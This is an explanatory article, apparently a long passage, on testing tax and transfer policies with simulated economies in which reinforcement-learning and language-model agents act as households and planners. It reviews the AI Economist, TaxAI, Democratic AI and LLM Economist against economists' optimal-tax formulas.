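# Using AI Simulations to Test Redistribution Policies

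## What does it mean to test redistribution in a simulation?

A redistribution policy is a tax, a transfer or a combination of the two that changes the distribution of income or wealth among households. To test one in a simulation, a researcher builds an artificial population, runs it with and without the policy, and compares the results. In older simulations, the households are survey records or follow rules that a programmer wrote. In newer ones, neural networks or large language models decide how much each household works, saves and spends. Some of these also use a network or language model as the government, called the planner, which sets the taxes and transfers.

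The policies tested are familiar. An income tax schedule sets a rate for each band of income. The marginal tax rate, which is the share of the next unit of income that goes in tax, affects behaviour most directly. An equal rebate returns revenue to everyone in the same amount. A universal basic income is a regular payment to every resident, whatever they earn. A targeted transfer goes only to households that meet some condition, usually a low income, and it tends to shrink as the household earns more. This reduction acts like a tax. A family that loses 50 pence of benefit for each extra pound it earns faces a marginal rate of 50%, on top of any income tax.

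### Why governments cannot simply try each policy

Four Scottish councils, Edinburgh, Fife, Glasgow and North Ayrshire, studied what it would take to pilot a basic income. The Citizen's Basic Income (CBI) Steering Group's *Frequently asked questions* put the cost of a three-year pilot at about £186 million, after savings on existing benefits and pensions but before the cost of running the scheme. Everyone in one area would have received a high payment, everyone in another a low one, and people in a similar area would have received nothing, for comparison. The councils could not change tax rates or personal allowances, so they needed the UK's tax and benefits departments to cooperate. In Fife Council's *Scottish public sector partners report on feasibility of basic income pilot*, Paul Vaughan, a member of the steering group, called a pilot desirable but not currently feasible.

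All of that would have tested only two payment levels. Basic income schemes also differ in who is eligible and which existing benefits they replace. Three options each for payment level, eligibility and benefits replaced make 27 possible schemes, not counting the different taxes that could fund them.

*From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (Xue, Zhou et al., 2025) sorts the obstacles to experiments on whole societies into cost, law and morality. None of these is absolute. *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates* (Saez, Slemrod and Giertz, 2009), a review of the evidence on how taxpayers react to tax rates, suggests randomly assigning people to different tax schedules, in the spirit of earlier American negative income tax experiments. Economists also study the tax changes that governments make, but a real reform rarely changes only one thing. Sweden's 1991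 reform replaced national income tax rates of up to 42% with a single 20% bracket. It also cut back deductions and reformed transfers, and it coincided with a sharp recession. The review points out that this makes the effect of the lower rates much harder to estimate.

### Three households and a flat tax

In a simple example, three households earn 20,000, 40,000 and 120,000 a year. The government taxes all income at 20% and shares the revenue equally. The tax raises 36,000, each household gets 12,000 back, and they end up with 28,000, 44,000 and 108,000.

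The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all households have the same income and approaches 1 when one household has all of it. It is the sum of the income gaps between every pair of households, divided by the number of households times their total income. Here it is 200,000 divided by 540,000, or 0.370, before the policy and 160,000 divided by 540,000, or 0.296, afterwards.

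So far nobody has changed their behaviour. Now suppose the top earner reacts to the tax by earning less, while the other two carry on as before.

| | No policy | Tax, no response | Top earner earns 10% less | Top earner earns 40% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 36,000 | 33,600 | 26,400 |
| Equal share | 0 | 12,000 | 11,200 | 8,800 |
| Poorest household ends with | 20,000 | 28,000 | 27,200 | 24,800 |
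| Middle household ends with | 40,000 | 44,000 | 43,200 | 40,800 |
| Top household ends with | 120,000 | 108,000 | 97,600 | 66,400 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.370 | 0.296 | 0.279 | 0.210 |

The poorest household gains 8,000, 7,200 or 4,800 depending on what the top earner does. If the top earner stopped earning, the pot would hold only the 12,000 that the other two paid in, and the poorest household would be back at 20,000. The arithmetic in every column is certain, but it is uncertain which column describes the real world, and the builder of a simulation has to get that right.

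This small example has all the parts of a simulated test. The population is three households with known incomes. The economy has almost no rules. It has no employers or prices, and the government pays out whatever it collects. The policy is the tax with its rebate, and the first column is the comparison run. The rule for how people respond is just a percentage that somebody picked. Larger simulations have the same parts, but with thousands or millions of households, firms that hire them, and wages that change.

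Subtracting the outcome of the comparison run from that of the run with the policy gives the treatment effect, the difference the policy makes. Outside a simulation, nobody can observe the same household both with and without a policy, so experimenters compare the averages of randomly formed groups. A simulation avoids this problem because the researcher can run the same households under both conditions. But if the response rule doesn't match how real households behave, the estimated effect may be wrong for them, however precise it is.

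The remaining part is the score. Economists use a formula called a social welfare function to turn everyone's outcomes into one number, and the choice of formula can decide which policy wins. The last column of the table has the best Gini coefficient, because the top earner has become so much poorer, but its poorest household has a lower income than in the other two columns with the tax. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model set income taxes with gross domestic product as the target. When it could plan in a simulated economy, it generally chose lower and less progressive taxes than when it couldn't, and simulated working hours rose. That result gives no reason to expect the same taxes to win if the target were the income of the poorest.

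### Measuring the response

Economists usually summarise the response to a tax rate as an elasticity of taxable income, which is the percentage change in reported income when the share of the next unit earned that a person keeps rises by one percent. In the example, the share kept falls by 20%, from 100% to 80%, so a 10% drop in earnings corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5, and a 40% drop to about 2.

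Saez and colleagues put the most reliable longer-run estimates between 0.12 and 0.4. With those values, the top earner would earn roughly 2% to 8% less, and the poorest household would end with about 27,400 to 27,800. These estimates make the 40% column implausible.

When only the top rate rises, behavioural responses can erase much of the expected revenue. Saez and colleagues split the revenue from such a rise into a mechanical effect, the extra revenue if nobody changed their behaviour, and a behavioural effect, the revenue lost because people report less income. The new rate applies only to income above a threshold, but the government loses all the tax on each dollar no longer reported. The share of the mechanical gain lost is *e* × *a* × *t*/(1 − *t*), where *e* is the elasticity of taxable income, *t* is the tax rate, and *a* is the average income of people in the top bracket divided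 by the part of that average above the threshold. For the top American bracket in 2006, with *t* at 35% and *a* at 1.6, an elasticity of 0.5 would erase 43% of the gain. In a similar calculation for the expiry of the Bush tax cuts, Giertz found that elasticities of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 would erase 12%, 31% and 62% of the projected revenue. Economists also use this elasticity to calculate the optimal top rate.

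So the exact elasticity matters, but researchers don't agree on it. Neisser (2021), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*, collected 1,720 estimates from 61 studies. The estimates averaged 0.287 for income before deductions and 0.403 for income after deductions. After accounting for differences in method, Neisser found that the after-deduction average could be anywhere from 0.074 to 0.827, and also found signs that researchers report some results more readily than others. Although Saez and colleagues give a range, they believe that no convincing estimate of the long-run elasticity exists.

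The elasticity depends partly on the tax system. It covers any way of reporting less income, including avoidance, evasion and taking pay in an untaxed form. Tax systems with more deductions give people more ways to react, so a government that closes deductions changes the elasticity. Working hours seem to be a small part of the response for some groups. According to Saez and colleagues, most economists put the response of hours close to zero for men of prime working age, though married women's decisions about whether to work do appear to respond. A simulated economy in which hours are the only choice leaves out the other ways households can reduce their reported income.

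The elasticity also describes only how people react to a tax rate, but a basic income gives them money too. Someone with an extra 12,000 a year might work less even if no tax rate had changed. Saez and colleagues mostly set this "income effect" aside because there was no compelling evidence that it is large for reported income. A researcher who simulates a basic income needs to consider it more carefully.

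For cash transfers, the companion measure is the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of an extra unit of money that a household spends within a stated period. This spending also affects other households because it becomes part of their income. In *Five Facts about MPCs*, Boehm, Fize and Jaravel (2025) measured the MPC by giving prepaid cards to randomly chosen people in a sample of about a thousand French adults and comparing their bank records with those of about ninety thousand untreated households. Recipients of an ordinary €300 card raised their total spending by 23% of the transfer, or about €69, within a month. For a €300 card that expired after three weeks, the figure was 61%. Most households spend well over €300 in three weeks anyway, so a rational shopper would have used up the expiring card first and otherwise spent as usual. A response rule based only on the amount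 of money would not reproduce the difference between the two cards.

### Four kinds of simulation

Four kinds of simulation are in use, and the main difference between them is where the response comes from.

Governments rely on tax-benefit microsimulation. The program takes survey data on real households, applies the tax and benefit rules to each one, and adds up the results. The European Commission's *EUROMOD Microsimulation* describes a model that does this for every EU member state. It is static and non-behavioural, so nobody in it works more or less because of a reform. It also usually assumes that people claim every benefit due to them and pay every tax they owe, though some country versions adjust for this. Run on the three households, such a model would produce the second column of the table but none of the columns after it. Its strengths are its detailed rules and realistic population,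 and its builders check the baseline against official statistics.

Analysts can add behaviour from outside the model. The University of Essex, which develops the EUROMOD software with the Commission, says users can link it to behavioural or macroeconomic models. Analysts can also add elasticities, but *A rich life cycle model of labor supply in Finland* (2025) explains that each elasticity describes a single pathway for a particular group, so one that fits a change in how long unemployment benefit lasts does not fit a change in its level. The paper favours a life-cycle model, which is likely to predict larger employment effects than microsimulation with elasticities added. General-equilibrium models capture more of the economy's response.

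An agent-based model starts with many separate decision-makers, whose choices and interactions produce the economy-wide results. In the rule-based version, the programmer specifies how they behave. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model, members of two groups on a grid stay or move depending on their nearest neighbours. Xue and colleagues stress that Schelling took this rule from intuition, with no psychological theory behind it and no data to set the preferences. Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996, used simple rules to explore topics such as migration, inheritance and the formation of markets. Models like these are useful for testing whether a mechanism could produce a pattern. Their weakness for tax policy is that a household whose rule is to spend 80% of its income will keep doing so under any tax, unless the programmer has written in a reaction.

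Trained agents learn how to behave instead of following a script. They use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a model in which each household decides how much to work and what fraction of its resources to consume, and its reward rises with consumption and leisure. The modeller doesn't specify how a household reacts to lower take-home pay. The household learns this by trying different choices and favouring those that earn more reward. The modeller still makes assumptions about behaviour, but does so by choosing the reward and the available actions rather than by writing a rule.

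An experiment by Brusatin and colleagues, which Rawat also covers, shows how much this matters. They took a rule-based economy of 1,000 worker households and 100 firms making consumer goods, and replaced some of those firms' hand-written pricing rules with learning, leaving the markets unchanged. The learners found three distinct ways of making a profit, and total output rose with the share of firms that learned.

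Rawat distinguishes two uses of a trained agent that are easy to confuse because the computer code is the same. The agent can calculate what perfectly rational households would do in a model too large to solve by older methods, or it can represent real people, who also learn from experience and make mistakes. Researchers can check the calculations where the answer is already known, and the model with the consumption and leisure rewards does reproduce textbook solutions in simple cases. To show that agents behave like real people, researchers need evidence about people. Kaplowitz, in work that Rawat reviews, simulated households that learn about saving from their own experience of employment and unemployment. Real unemployed households that used to have few assets spend about 50% of a stimulus payment, compared with 34% for those that used to have more, and the simulated households showed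 a gap of about 20 percentage points. That is decent evidence for one response of one kind of household. Researchers who train whole economies usually have less evidence. In most of the macroeconomic work Rawat surveys, "convergence" means that training stopped changing the agents' behaviour, which does not prove that they reached an equilibrium of the model.

Language-model agents, the newest kind, need no reward and no economic training. The researcher writes a persona, a text that tells the model whom to play (age, job, income, perhaps opinions), describes the situation, and takes the model's answer as the person's choice. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effects on work, argues that language models may be able to stand in for people in situations that no historical data cover, because they have learned from vast records of human reasoning and behaviour. Chopra and colleagues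 used language-model agents to simulate the labour-force participation of 8.4 million New Yorkers and checked the totals against census and labour statistics.

This approach assumes that the text a model learned from contains the way people respond, and that a persona is enough to elicit the right response for each person. *Position* itself warns that the answers may reflect the model's quirks and biases instead of the population. In the three-household example, the top earner's cut in earnings would be whatever the model writes when a researcher asks it to be someone who earns 120,000 a year and has just learned of a 20% tax.

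## How do trained agents design taxes, and do the results hold with people?

Economists calculated optimal taxes long before anyone trained a neural network to set them, and researchers still judge the networks against the economists' best-known formula. Emmanuel Saez, one of the authors of the elasticity review above, published it in 2001. For a given income, the rate that maximises social welfare is:

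marginal rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

Here *e* is the elasticity of taxable income, and *a* describes the shape of the income distribution at that point. For the top bracket, it is the same *a* as in the earlier revenue calculation. *G* is the government's value judgement of how much an extra pound is worth when it goes to people above that income, compared with the average person. A *G* of 0.2 means that pound counts for a fifth as much. If *G* is 1, the government sees no point in moving money from these people to anyone else, so the rate is zero.

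The top-bracket formula follows from the revenue calculation. Suppose the government raises the top rate just enough to collect one more pound if nobody reacts. It loses *e* × *a* × *t*/(1 − *t*) of that pound because people report less income, and the people who pay it suffer a loss worth *G*. At the best rate, the two losses add up to one pound, so 1 − *G* = *e* × *a* × *t*/(1 − *t*). Solving for *t* gives the formula.

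With *G* at 0.2 and *a* at 2, an elasticity of 0.25 gives 0.8/1.3, or about 62%, and one of 0.5 gives 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. The ends of the range that Neisser found for income after deductions, 0.074 and 0.827, would give about 84% and 33%. So two governments with the same values and income distribution could set very different taxes because they believed different estimates.

The formula also assumes that each person makes a single decision, and that nobody's decision changes anyone else's income. In a real economy, a rich person who works less may buy less from poorer people, and people can move income from one year to the next. Economists have no general formula that accounts for these effects, so some researchers turned to trained agents.

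### A small economy with a learning government

The best-known attempt came from Salesforce and Harvard. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built an artificial economy, trained a planner to set its taxes, and tested one of the resulting taxes with people. They revised the experiments in a second paper with the same main title (2021) and published the final version in *Science Advances* (2022).

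The economy is a simple video game called Gather-Trade-Build. In the smaller version, four workers move around a 25-by-25 grid and collect wood and stone. One unit of each makes a house, which pays its builder between 10 and 30 coins depending on the builder's skill. Workers can also buy and sell wood and stone in an open market. Everything they do takes effort, and building a house takes ten times as much as moving one step. A worker's reward falls with effort and rises with coins, though each extra coin adds a little less than the one before.

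The workers took up different jobs without the researchers assigning them. In the 2020 version, each house earned its builder 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 or 22.2 coins, depending on which of the four workers built it. After training, the two least skilled workers stopped building and sold materials, while the most skilled bought materials and built. The second most skilled built a few houses early on and then switched to selling.

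Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner picks a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of five percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. At the end of the year, it collects the tax and shares the revenue equally. The planner observes incomes, possessions and market prices, but not skill. Real governments can't observe skill directly either, so they tax income rather than earning ability.

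The planner usually tries to maximize equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, rescaled so that it is 0 when one worker has everything. For the three households in the first section, the score is 80,000 with no tax and 100,000 with the flat tax if nobody changes their earnings in response. If the top earner cuts earnings by 40%, the score is still about 90,000, even though total income falls by more than a quarter. A planner with a different target could reach a different conclusion, which the later section on values covers.

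### Training the workers and the planner together

Zheng and colleagues describe the training as two loops. In the inner loop, the workers learn by playing through the ten years repeatedly. They share one neural network but behave differently because each worker's inputs include its own skill, position and possessions. In the outer loop, the planner learns in the same way, except that its reward is the improvement in the social score. Both networks learn at the same time, so the workers don't finish learning before the planner makes its next change.

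This makes training unstable. Workers that have just adapted to a 30% tax may then face a 60% tax. The planner may get a bad score for a good tax because the workers have not yet learned to respond to it. Worse, workers that are still inept early in training spend a lot of effort, pay a lot of tax and earn very little, so they may learn to do nothing at all.

The remedy was to make the problem harder in stages. The workers first learned in a world without taxes, where the penalty for effort started low and gradually rose to its full level. Taxes came next, with a cap on rates that rose from 10% to 100%. During this period the program also pushed the planner to choose rates almost at random, a technique called entropy regularisation, so that the workers met many different schedules before the planner started pursuing its target. In the 2022 experiments, the planner began optimising in earnest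 after about 30 million steps of a billion-step training run. Zheng and colleagues found that the planner failed to improve when it started too early.

Having simulated workers relearn their behaviour under every new tax takes a lot of effort, but it avoids a problem with older methods, at least within the simulation. Economists have long worried that patterns of behaviour measured under one policy may not hold under another, an objection known as the Lucas critique.

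### What the planner achieved

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on a problem that theory had already solved. They set up a one-step economy of 100 workers who choose only how long to work, so that the assumptions of the Saez formula hold. The planner had no access to the formula but arrived at nearly the same tax schedule, and the difference in social welfare was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the training can find the right tax for a given response by workers. But that response was an input, because the disutility of work in this economy rises with hours to the power of 3.5, which fixes every worker's elasticity at 1/2.5, or 0.4.

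In the full game, the 2020 planner beat the Saez formula by 16% on equality times productivity. Compared with no tax, it raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. The 2022 gains over the formula were smaller, at about 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. On a second target, which adds up workers' wellbeing with more weight on those with less money, the gains were about 8% and 2%.

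One likely reason for the smaller gains is that the formula was better tuned. In 2020 the researchers estimated the workers' elasticity from their behaviour and used that estimate in the formula. For the later versions, Zheng and colleagues tried many elasticities and kept the one that gave the formula its best score. In the four-worker game the best value was around 3, although a standard regression on the same economy gave about 0.87. If *G* is 0.2 and *a* is 2, as before, an elasticity of 3 implies a tax rate of 12%, while 0.87 implies 31%.

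Trade is much of the reason the formula does better with the "wrong" elasticity. When the planner raised the rate on a high bracket that only the best builder reached, the builder bought less wood and stone, and the price of materials fell. The two least skilled workers then earned less, though the higher rate never applied to them. The formula leaves out this side effect, and a higher elasticity partly makes up for it by lowering the rates. This is the project's most useful economic result because it identifies a way for a tax on the rich to hurt the poor that a standard calculation would miss, though it can't show how large the effect is in a real economy.

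These workers react to taxes much more strongly than people seem to. Even the regression estimate of 0.87 is more than twice the top of the range that Saez and colleagues consider most reliable for real taxpayers. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the tax rates that suit these workers to suit anyone else.

The rates also depend on the map. Repeated training runs in the same setting produced similar schedules, which suggests the results were not just luck, but different settings produced quite different ones. In one layout, water divides the world into a rich half and a poor half. The planner taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins less heavily than those below 84 if the two most skilled workers started in the rich half, and more heavily if they started in the poor half. Zheng and colleagues rightly see this as evidence that the planner adapts well. They also say the economies are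 too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules, which would be a serious drawback for a finance minister who had to defend one.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review that shares an author with the AI Economist, also points to a political problem. It reports that the learned marginal rates exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% for lower earners, which few governments would consider. The equal rebate weakens this criticism. A high marginal rate at the bottom, combined with a payment to everyone, works much like a benefit that shrinks as people earn more, and in the simulation the least skilled workers received more than they paid. But they also kept little of each extra coin they earned, and real voters might well object to that.

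### Gaming the tax

The highest-earning workers found they could pay less tax by bunching their income into some years and earning little in others. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 70.

Bunching income into one period lowers a worker's tax only where rates fall as income rises. If the rate were 20% on the first 100 coins and 50% above that, earning 200 coins in one period instead of 100 in each of two would raise the total tax from 40 coins to 70. Workers did not bunch income under the progressive American schedule. Zheng and colleagues call the practice tax gaming rather than evasion because workers in this economy can't hide income. The planner lost more revenue as gaming increased but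 still collected more than the alternatives did.

Trained agents can find tax loopholes that nobody thought of in advance, which is an advantage over agents that follow fixed rules. But they can only find loopholes that the simulation contains, and Gather-Trade-Build has no deductions or untaxed forms of pay.

### A larger and more realistic economy

In *TaxAI*, presented in 2024, Mi, Xia and colleagues criticised the AI Economist for its small population of four or ten workers, its lack of saving and its lack of real data. They built their own simulator on the Bewley-Aiyagari model, which economists use to study the distribution of wealth. In this model, households face unpredictable changes in productivity and cannot borrow, so they save for bad years. Households end up with different amounts of wealth because their luck differs.

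Each household in TaxAI chooses how long to work and how much of its resources to save. A single firm turns labour and capital into goods, a financial intermediary lends out the savings, and wages depend on how much labour and capital there is. Occasionally a household enters a "super-star" state in which its productivity is far above average. The starting conditions come from the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, an American survey of household wealth. The government sets public spending and the level and steepness of an income tax and a wealth tax. It observes only the wage rate and averages for the richest 10% and the poorest 50%.

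Mi and colleagues compared nine ways of running this economy. The two traditional ones were a free market without taxes and a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best of many trial policies. The other seven were forms of reinforcement learning. The table shows selected results for 100 households when the government's target was social welfare. GDP is in the model's own units, and runs lasted at most 300 years.

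| Method | Years the economy lasted | Social welfare | GDP per head | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free market | 1 | 2.9 | 4.3 million | 0.79 |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 6.9 | 12 million | 0.54 |
| MADDPG (learning) | 204 | 1,345 | 1.0 million | 0.61 |
| HATRPO (learning) | 300 | 1,945 | 17 million | 0.52 |
| BMFAC (learning) | 293 | 3,722 | 2.8 million | 0.48 |

Learning clearly beat the traditional methods on the chosen target, but GDP per head differed by a factor of 17 between two learning methods, MADDPG and HATRPO, with the same economy and the same target. At most one of these outcomes can be the best available, and a government that had run only one method could not have known how far off it was. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning in general can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something has gone wrong. The free-market result is also unrealistic despite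 the realistic starting data, since real economies with low taxes do not break down after a year.

TaxAI can simulate 10,000 households, but only two of the seven learning methods produced a result at that size. The genetic algorithm beat all seven learning methods when there were ten households and GDP was the target.

Mi and colleagues also found that their trained households worked and consumed less, which lowered their tax bills and raised their overall wellbeing compared with households that acted at random or followed the genetic algorithm. The paper describes this as "tax evasion," but it is the ordinary disincentive effect that the elasticity measures, and the households had no way to conceal income.

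### The AI Economist's tax in a game with people

The results so far all come from simulated workers. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues recruited Americans to play as the workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Groups of four played four five-minute games, each under a different system: no tax, the American federal schedule, the Saez formula and a learned tax. The order was random because people get better with practice. Each participant received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their coins and effort in the game, which gave them some reason to try. Average total pay was $11.26 for about half an hour.

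The researchers had to change the game considerably for human players. They removed trading because they couldn't design a trading screen that people found usable. Building was the only action that required effort. People earned less than the trained workers, so the researchers divided the income thresholds by three to keep every bracket in use. The game also showed players how many more houses would be worth building that year.

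In the first batch of 57 games, played by 58 people, the learned tax did about as well as the Saez formula and the federal schedule on equality times productivity, and only its lead over the free market was statistically significant. In the second batch of 68 games, played by 57 people, the learned tax significantly beat all three alternatives on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to players with fewer coins.

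That is a respectable result for a tax that nobody adjusted for human players, apart from the thresholds, but it does not test the 16% gain. The planner behind that gain could change its rates every year, whereas people faced one fixed schedule with high rates on middling incomes. In simulation, that schedule had performed about as well as the Saez formula. The researchers had chosen it from several candidates after finding that planners with more random choices worked less well with people. The human game also had no trading, which was how taxes on the best builder had affected everyone else in simulation.

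The analysis also has a weakness. Zheng and colleagues dropped 14 of the 125 games because total production was below 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of lost connections or players who weren't taking part. They were probably right in most cases, but production is part of what the experiment was measuring, and a tax that made people give up would also produce games like these.

The players blocked one another's access to wood and stone, and sometimes trapped each other in corners. The trained workers had never done this, so the planner's training had not included it. The researchers attribute the behavior partly to the lack of trading, since players who can't buy materials have more reason to guard them. The results in the 2022 version come only from simulated workers.

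### Training on imitations of people

A planner can only prepare for human behaviour if its training includes some. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) built their method around this idea in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. They also trained the planner to win votes instead of giving it a formula for social welfare.

Their game has four players and ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same smaller amount. In the equal version, all four receive 10. Players decide how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it among them. The researchers compared their learned rule with three standard ones. A strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. A libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. A liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the share of their own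 coins they contributed, so a poor player who gives everything receives more from the fund than a rich one who gives half.

Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while each of the other three players has 2 coins and contributes both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Paid to the rich player | Paid to each poorer player | Rich player's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
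| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Under the first and third rules, the rich player would have been better off keeping all 10 coins. If that player stops contributing, most of the fund disappears. A tax planner faces the same problem on a larger scale, because a rule that takes too much from the richest leaves less to share out.

Koster and colleagues collected about 4,000 records of people playing pilot games and trained neural networks to predict what a person would contribute next. A simple model determined how these virtual players voted, based on how much they received relative to their starting coins. Over many simulated games, the planner learned to divide the fund to win the most votes. The researchers then tested the planner with new people, added the new data and repeated the process.

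In the main test, 2,508 new participants from the UK and the USA played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under one of the standard rules, in varying order, and then voted. They could earn up to £8 in 20 to 30 minutes. The share of votes for each rule set the chance that the group would play a final paid block under it. The learned rule won 66% of votes against strict egalitarian, 61% against libertarian and 54.5% against liberal egalitarian. When starting coins were most unequal, it won 47% against liberal egalitarian, which was not reliably different from an even split.

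The learned rule was close to liberal egalitarian but harsher on free riders, returning almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. It also won more votes than people trained to divide the fund. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players for about an hour, paid them £2 for each vote they won, and had 244 new players compare them with the learned rule, which won 62% of the votes.

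The third test is the most relevant to whether trained agents can stand in for people. The researchers trained a second planner in the same way, but on players that learned to maximise their own earnings, much as the workers in the AI Economist do. Then 736 new participants tried both planners' rules, and 57% preferred the one trained on imitations of people. When players started with unequal amounts, the second planner had learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, which should have won it three votes out of four. But real rich players quickly stopped contributing, and the poorer players lost out too. When all four players started with the same amount, the two rules were about equally popular. So the self-interested agents were a fair substitute for people when players started equal but misleading in the other conditions, and the researchers could not have known this without running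 the game with people.

The virtual players learned by imitating people who played under older rules, but people may behave differently under a new one. This brings back the Lucas critique, which trained workers were supposed to avoid. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox, because designing a good rule requires a good model of people, but learning how people respond to the rule requires having the rule. They describe a later method, HCMD-zero, that starts from a random rule and alternates between collecting human votes and retraining. After about seven rounds, it produced a rule that was more popular than strong alternatives devised by people. Another project let simulated players adapt fully to each rule before the planner changed it, and the resulting rule also carried over to new groups of people in the same kind of game. Other researchers have since used language models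 as the planner, which the next section covers.

### From a game to a national tax

Economists have studied cooperation for decades with small games played for money. Koster and colleagues saw contributions collapse under equal sharing, as earlier experimenters had, but success in such a game is still weak evidence about a national tax.

The games leave out avoidance, evasion and most other ways people respond to a tax. The players on Mechanical Turk could respond only by building fewer houses. In Democratic AI, players were given coins without working for them and chose how many to contribute, whereas a tax is compulsory and falls on money that people feel they have earned.

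The experiments are also much shorter than the time people take to adjust to a real tax. A taxpayer may react to a new rate over several years, by training for a different job, retiring early or moving abroad. A player has only a few minutes to react, has a few dollars at stake, and can't leave for another game with lower rates. A tax that looks harmless in the game could therefore do a great deal of damage over several years, and one that looks damaging could turn out to be harmless if people eventually get used to it.

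Scale also matters. In Democratic AI, each player could see the effect of their own choices on a group of four, and one rich player who stopped giving could ruin the fund for everyone. No single taxpayer has that much power over a national budget. A country also has employers, prices and a government that borrows, through which a tax can affect people who never pay it. Players in Democratic AI learned each rule by experiencing it, whereas voters mostly hear about a tax before they pay it, often from politicians who disagree about what it will do. Koster and colleagues note that people sometimes act differently when they learn about a rule from a description.

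A failure in the game is more informative than a success. The rule trained on self-interested players broke down because the richest player stopped contributing, even though the conditions were simple and exactly as the designers had specified. Anyone proposing a tax based on the same assumptions would need a good explanation of why the rich would keep contributing in a real country when they stopped in a half-hour game.

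## How do language-model agents design taxes?

The AI Economist's planner took a billion training steps and had to be retrained for each new economy. A language model needs only a new description of the economy and the goal. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used language models for both the taxpayers and the government.

### An economy made of prompts

The 100 workers all run on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, but each has its own skill level and persona. Skill is what a worker earns per hour. The researchers drew skills at random from a curve they had fitted to the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, and kept them fixed throughout a run. At every step, each worker chooses how many hours to work per week, from 0 to 100, and its income is those hours times its skill.

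The planner is the same language model with a different prompt. It sets marginal rates for seven income brackets, starting from a flat tax or the American federal schedule. It can raise or lower each rate by up to 20 percentage points once per tax year. A tax year lasts 128 steps, so a standard run of 3,000 steps covers about 23 tax years. All the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The economy is simpler than the AI Economist's, with no materials, trade or map.

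During a run, the program adds the results so far to each new prompt, while the language model itself stays the same. The prompt includes the spread of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores, and the best schedule tried so far. It also contains instructions to try varied rates at first and then settle on whichever scored highest. Karten and colleagues call this in-context reinforcement learning. In their tests, the planner reached 84.9% of the best attainable welfare with both instructions, 77.9% without the instruction to explore, and 63.0% without the instruction to settle.

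The length of the tax year mattered about as much. The planner reached 62.3% of the best attainable welfare when it changed rates every 8 steps, and 90% when it changed them every 128 steps. Longer tax years did not improve welfare further, because the workers stopped adjusting after about 120 steps. The AI Economist's planner had the same problem when it started too early.

### What the planner maximises

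A worker's utility rises with income after tax and rebate, and falls with hours worked. The planner's score is the sum of all workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's pre-tax income, which gives low earners more weight.

Because this weighting uses what workers currently earn, rather than what they could earn, the score can rise when someone earns less. If we count only money as utility for simplicity, the three households earning 20,000, 40,000 and 120,000 have a score of 3.0 without the 20% flat tax and 3.4 with it. If the poorest household then halves its earnings, all three end up with less money, but the score rises to 3.9. A planner that pursues this score therefore has some reason to favour taxes that discourage low earners from working.

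In the seven-bracket version, each worker also decides whether it is satisfied with its taxes, and the program applies a penalty that reduces the utility of those who are not. Karten and colleagues had language models choose the size of the penalty, so that a tax one bracket away from what suits the worker halves its utility. In one example, an entrepreneur with an income of about $180,000 keeps 68% of the next dollar, against a target of at least 65%, and pays 22% of total income in tax, against a limit of 25%, so it is satisfied. Both thresholds are those of an imaginary entrepreneur, whom a language model made up from demographic statistics.

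### Did the model beat the economists?

In this version, the planner's final schedule scored 93% higher than the American federal rates. It flattened the lowest four brackets and cut the top rate by five percentage points.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the penalty. If every worker went from dissatisfied to satisfied, with hours and incomes unchanged, utility would double and the score would rise by 100%. Karten and colleagues follow one worker whose utility starts about 30,000 units below what it would be without the penalty, and this gap has almost closed by the end. So a large part of the 93% may come from tax rates that made the language model answer "satisfied" more often. The researchers also ran a version with three brackets and no penalty, but their chart for it leaves out the baseline. The "American" system in the comparison is only the federal rate table plus an equal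 rebate, with no deductions, state taxes or benefits.

In the experiments in *LLM Economist*, tax schedules from Saez's formula scored higher than the planner's with both three and seven brackets. This conflicts with the abstract, which says the planner's taxes "improve aggregate social welfare relative to Saez solutions", and with the paper's listing at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, which repeats the claim. With seven brackets, the Saez schedule scored 114% above the federal rates and about 10% above the planner's schedule. Karten and colleagues put the planner within 10% to 35% of the Saez optimum across the two cases.

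The claim may come from earlier experiments in the same project. *Simulating Tax Policy* (Kleiner, 2025), a co-author's undergraduate thesis, does report that the learned taxes beat Saez's formula. However, the name "Saez" refers to different things across the three comparisons.

| Comparison | How the researchers found the "Saez" schedule | Higher welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Karten and colleagues, seven brackets | Tried small changes to the planner's own schedule and kept the best | Saez |
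| Karten and colleagues, three brackets | Applied the formula, with elasticities measured around the planner's schedule | Saez |
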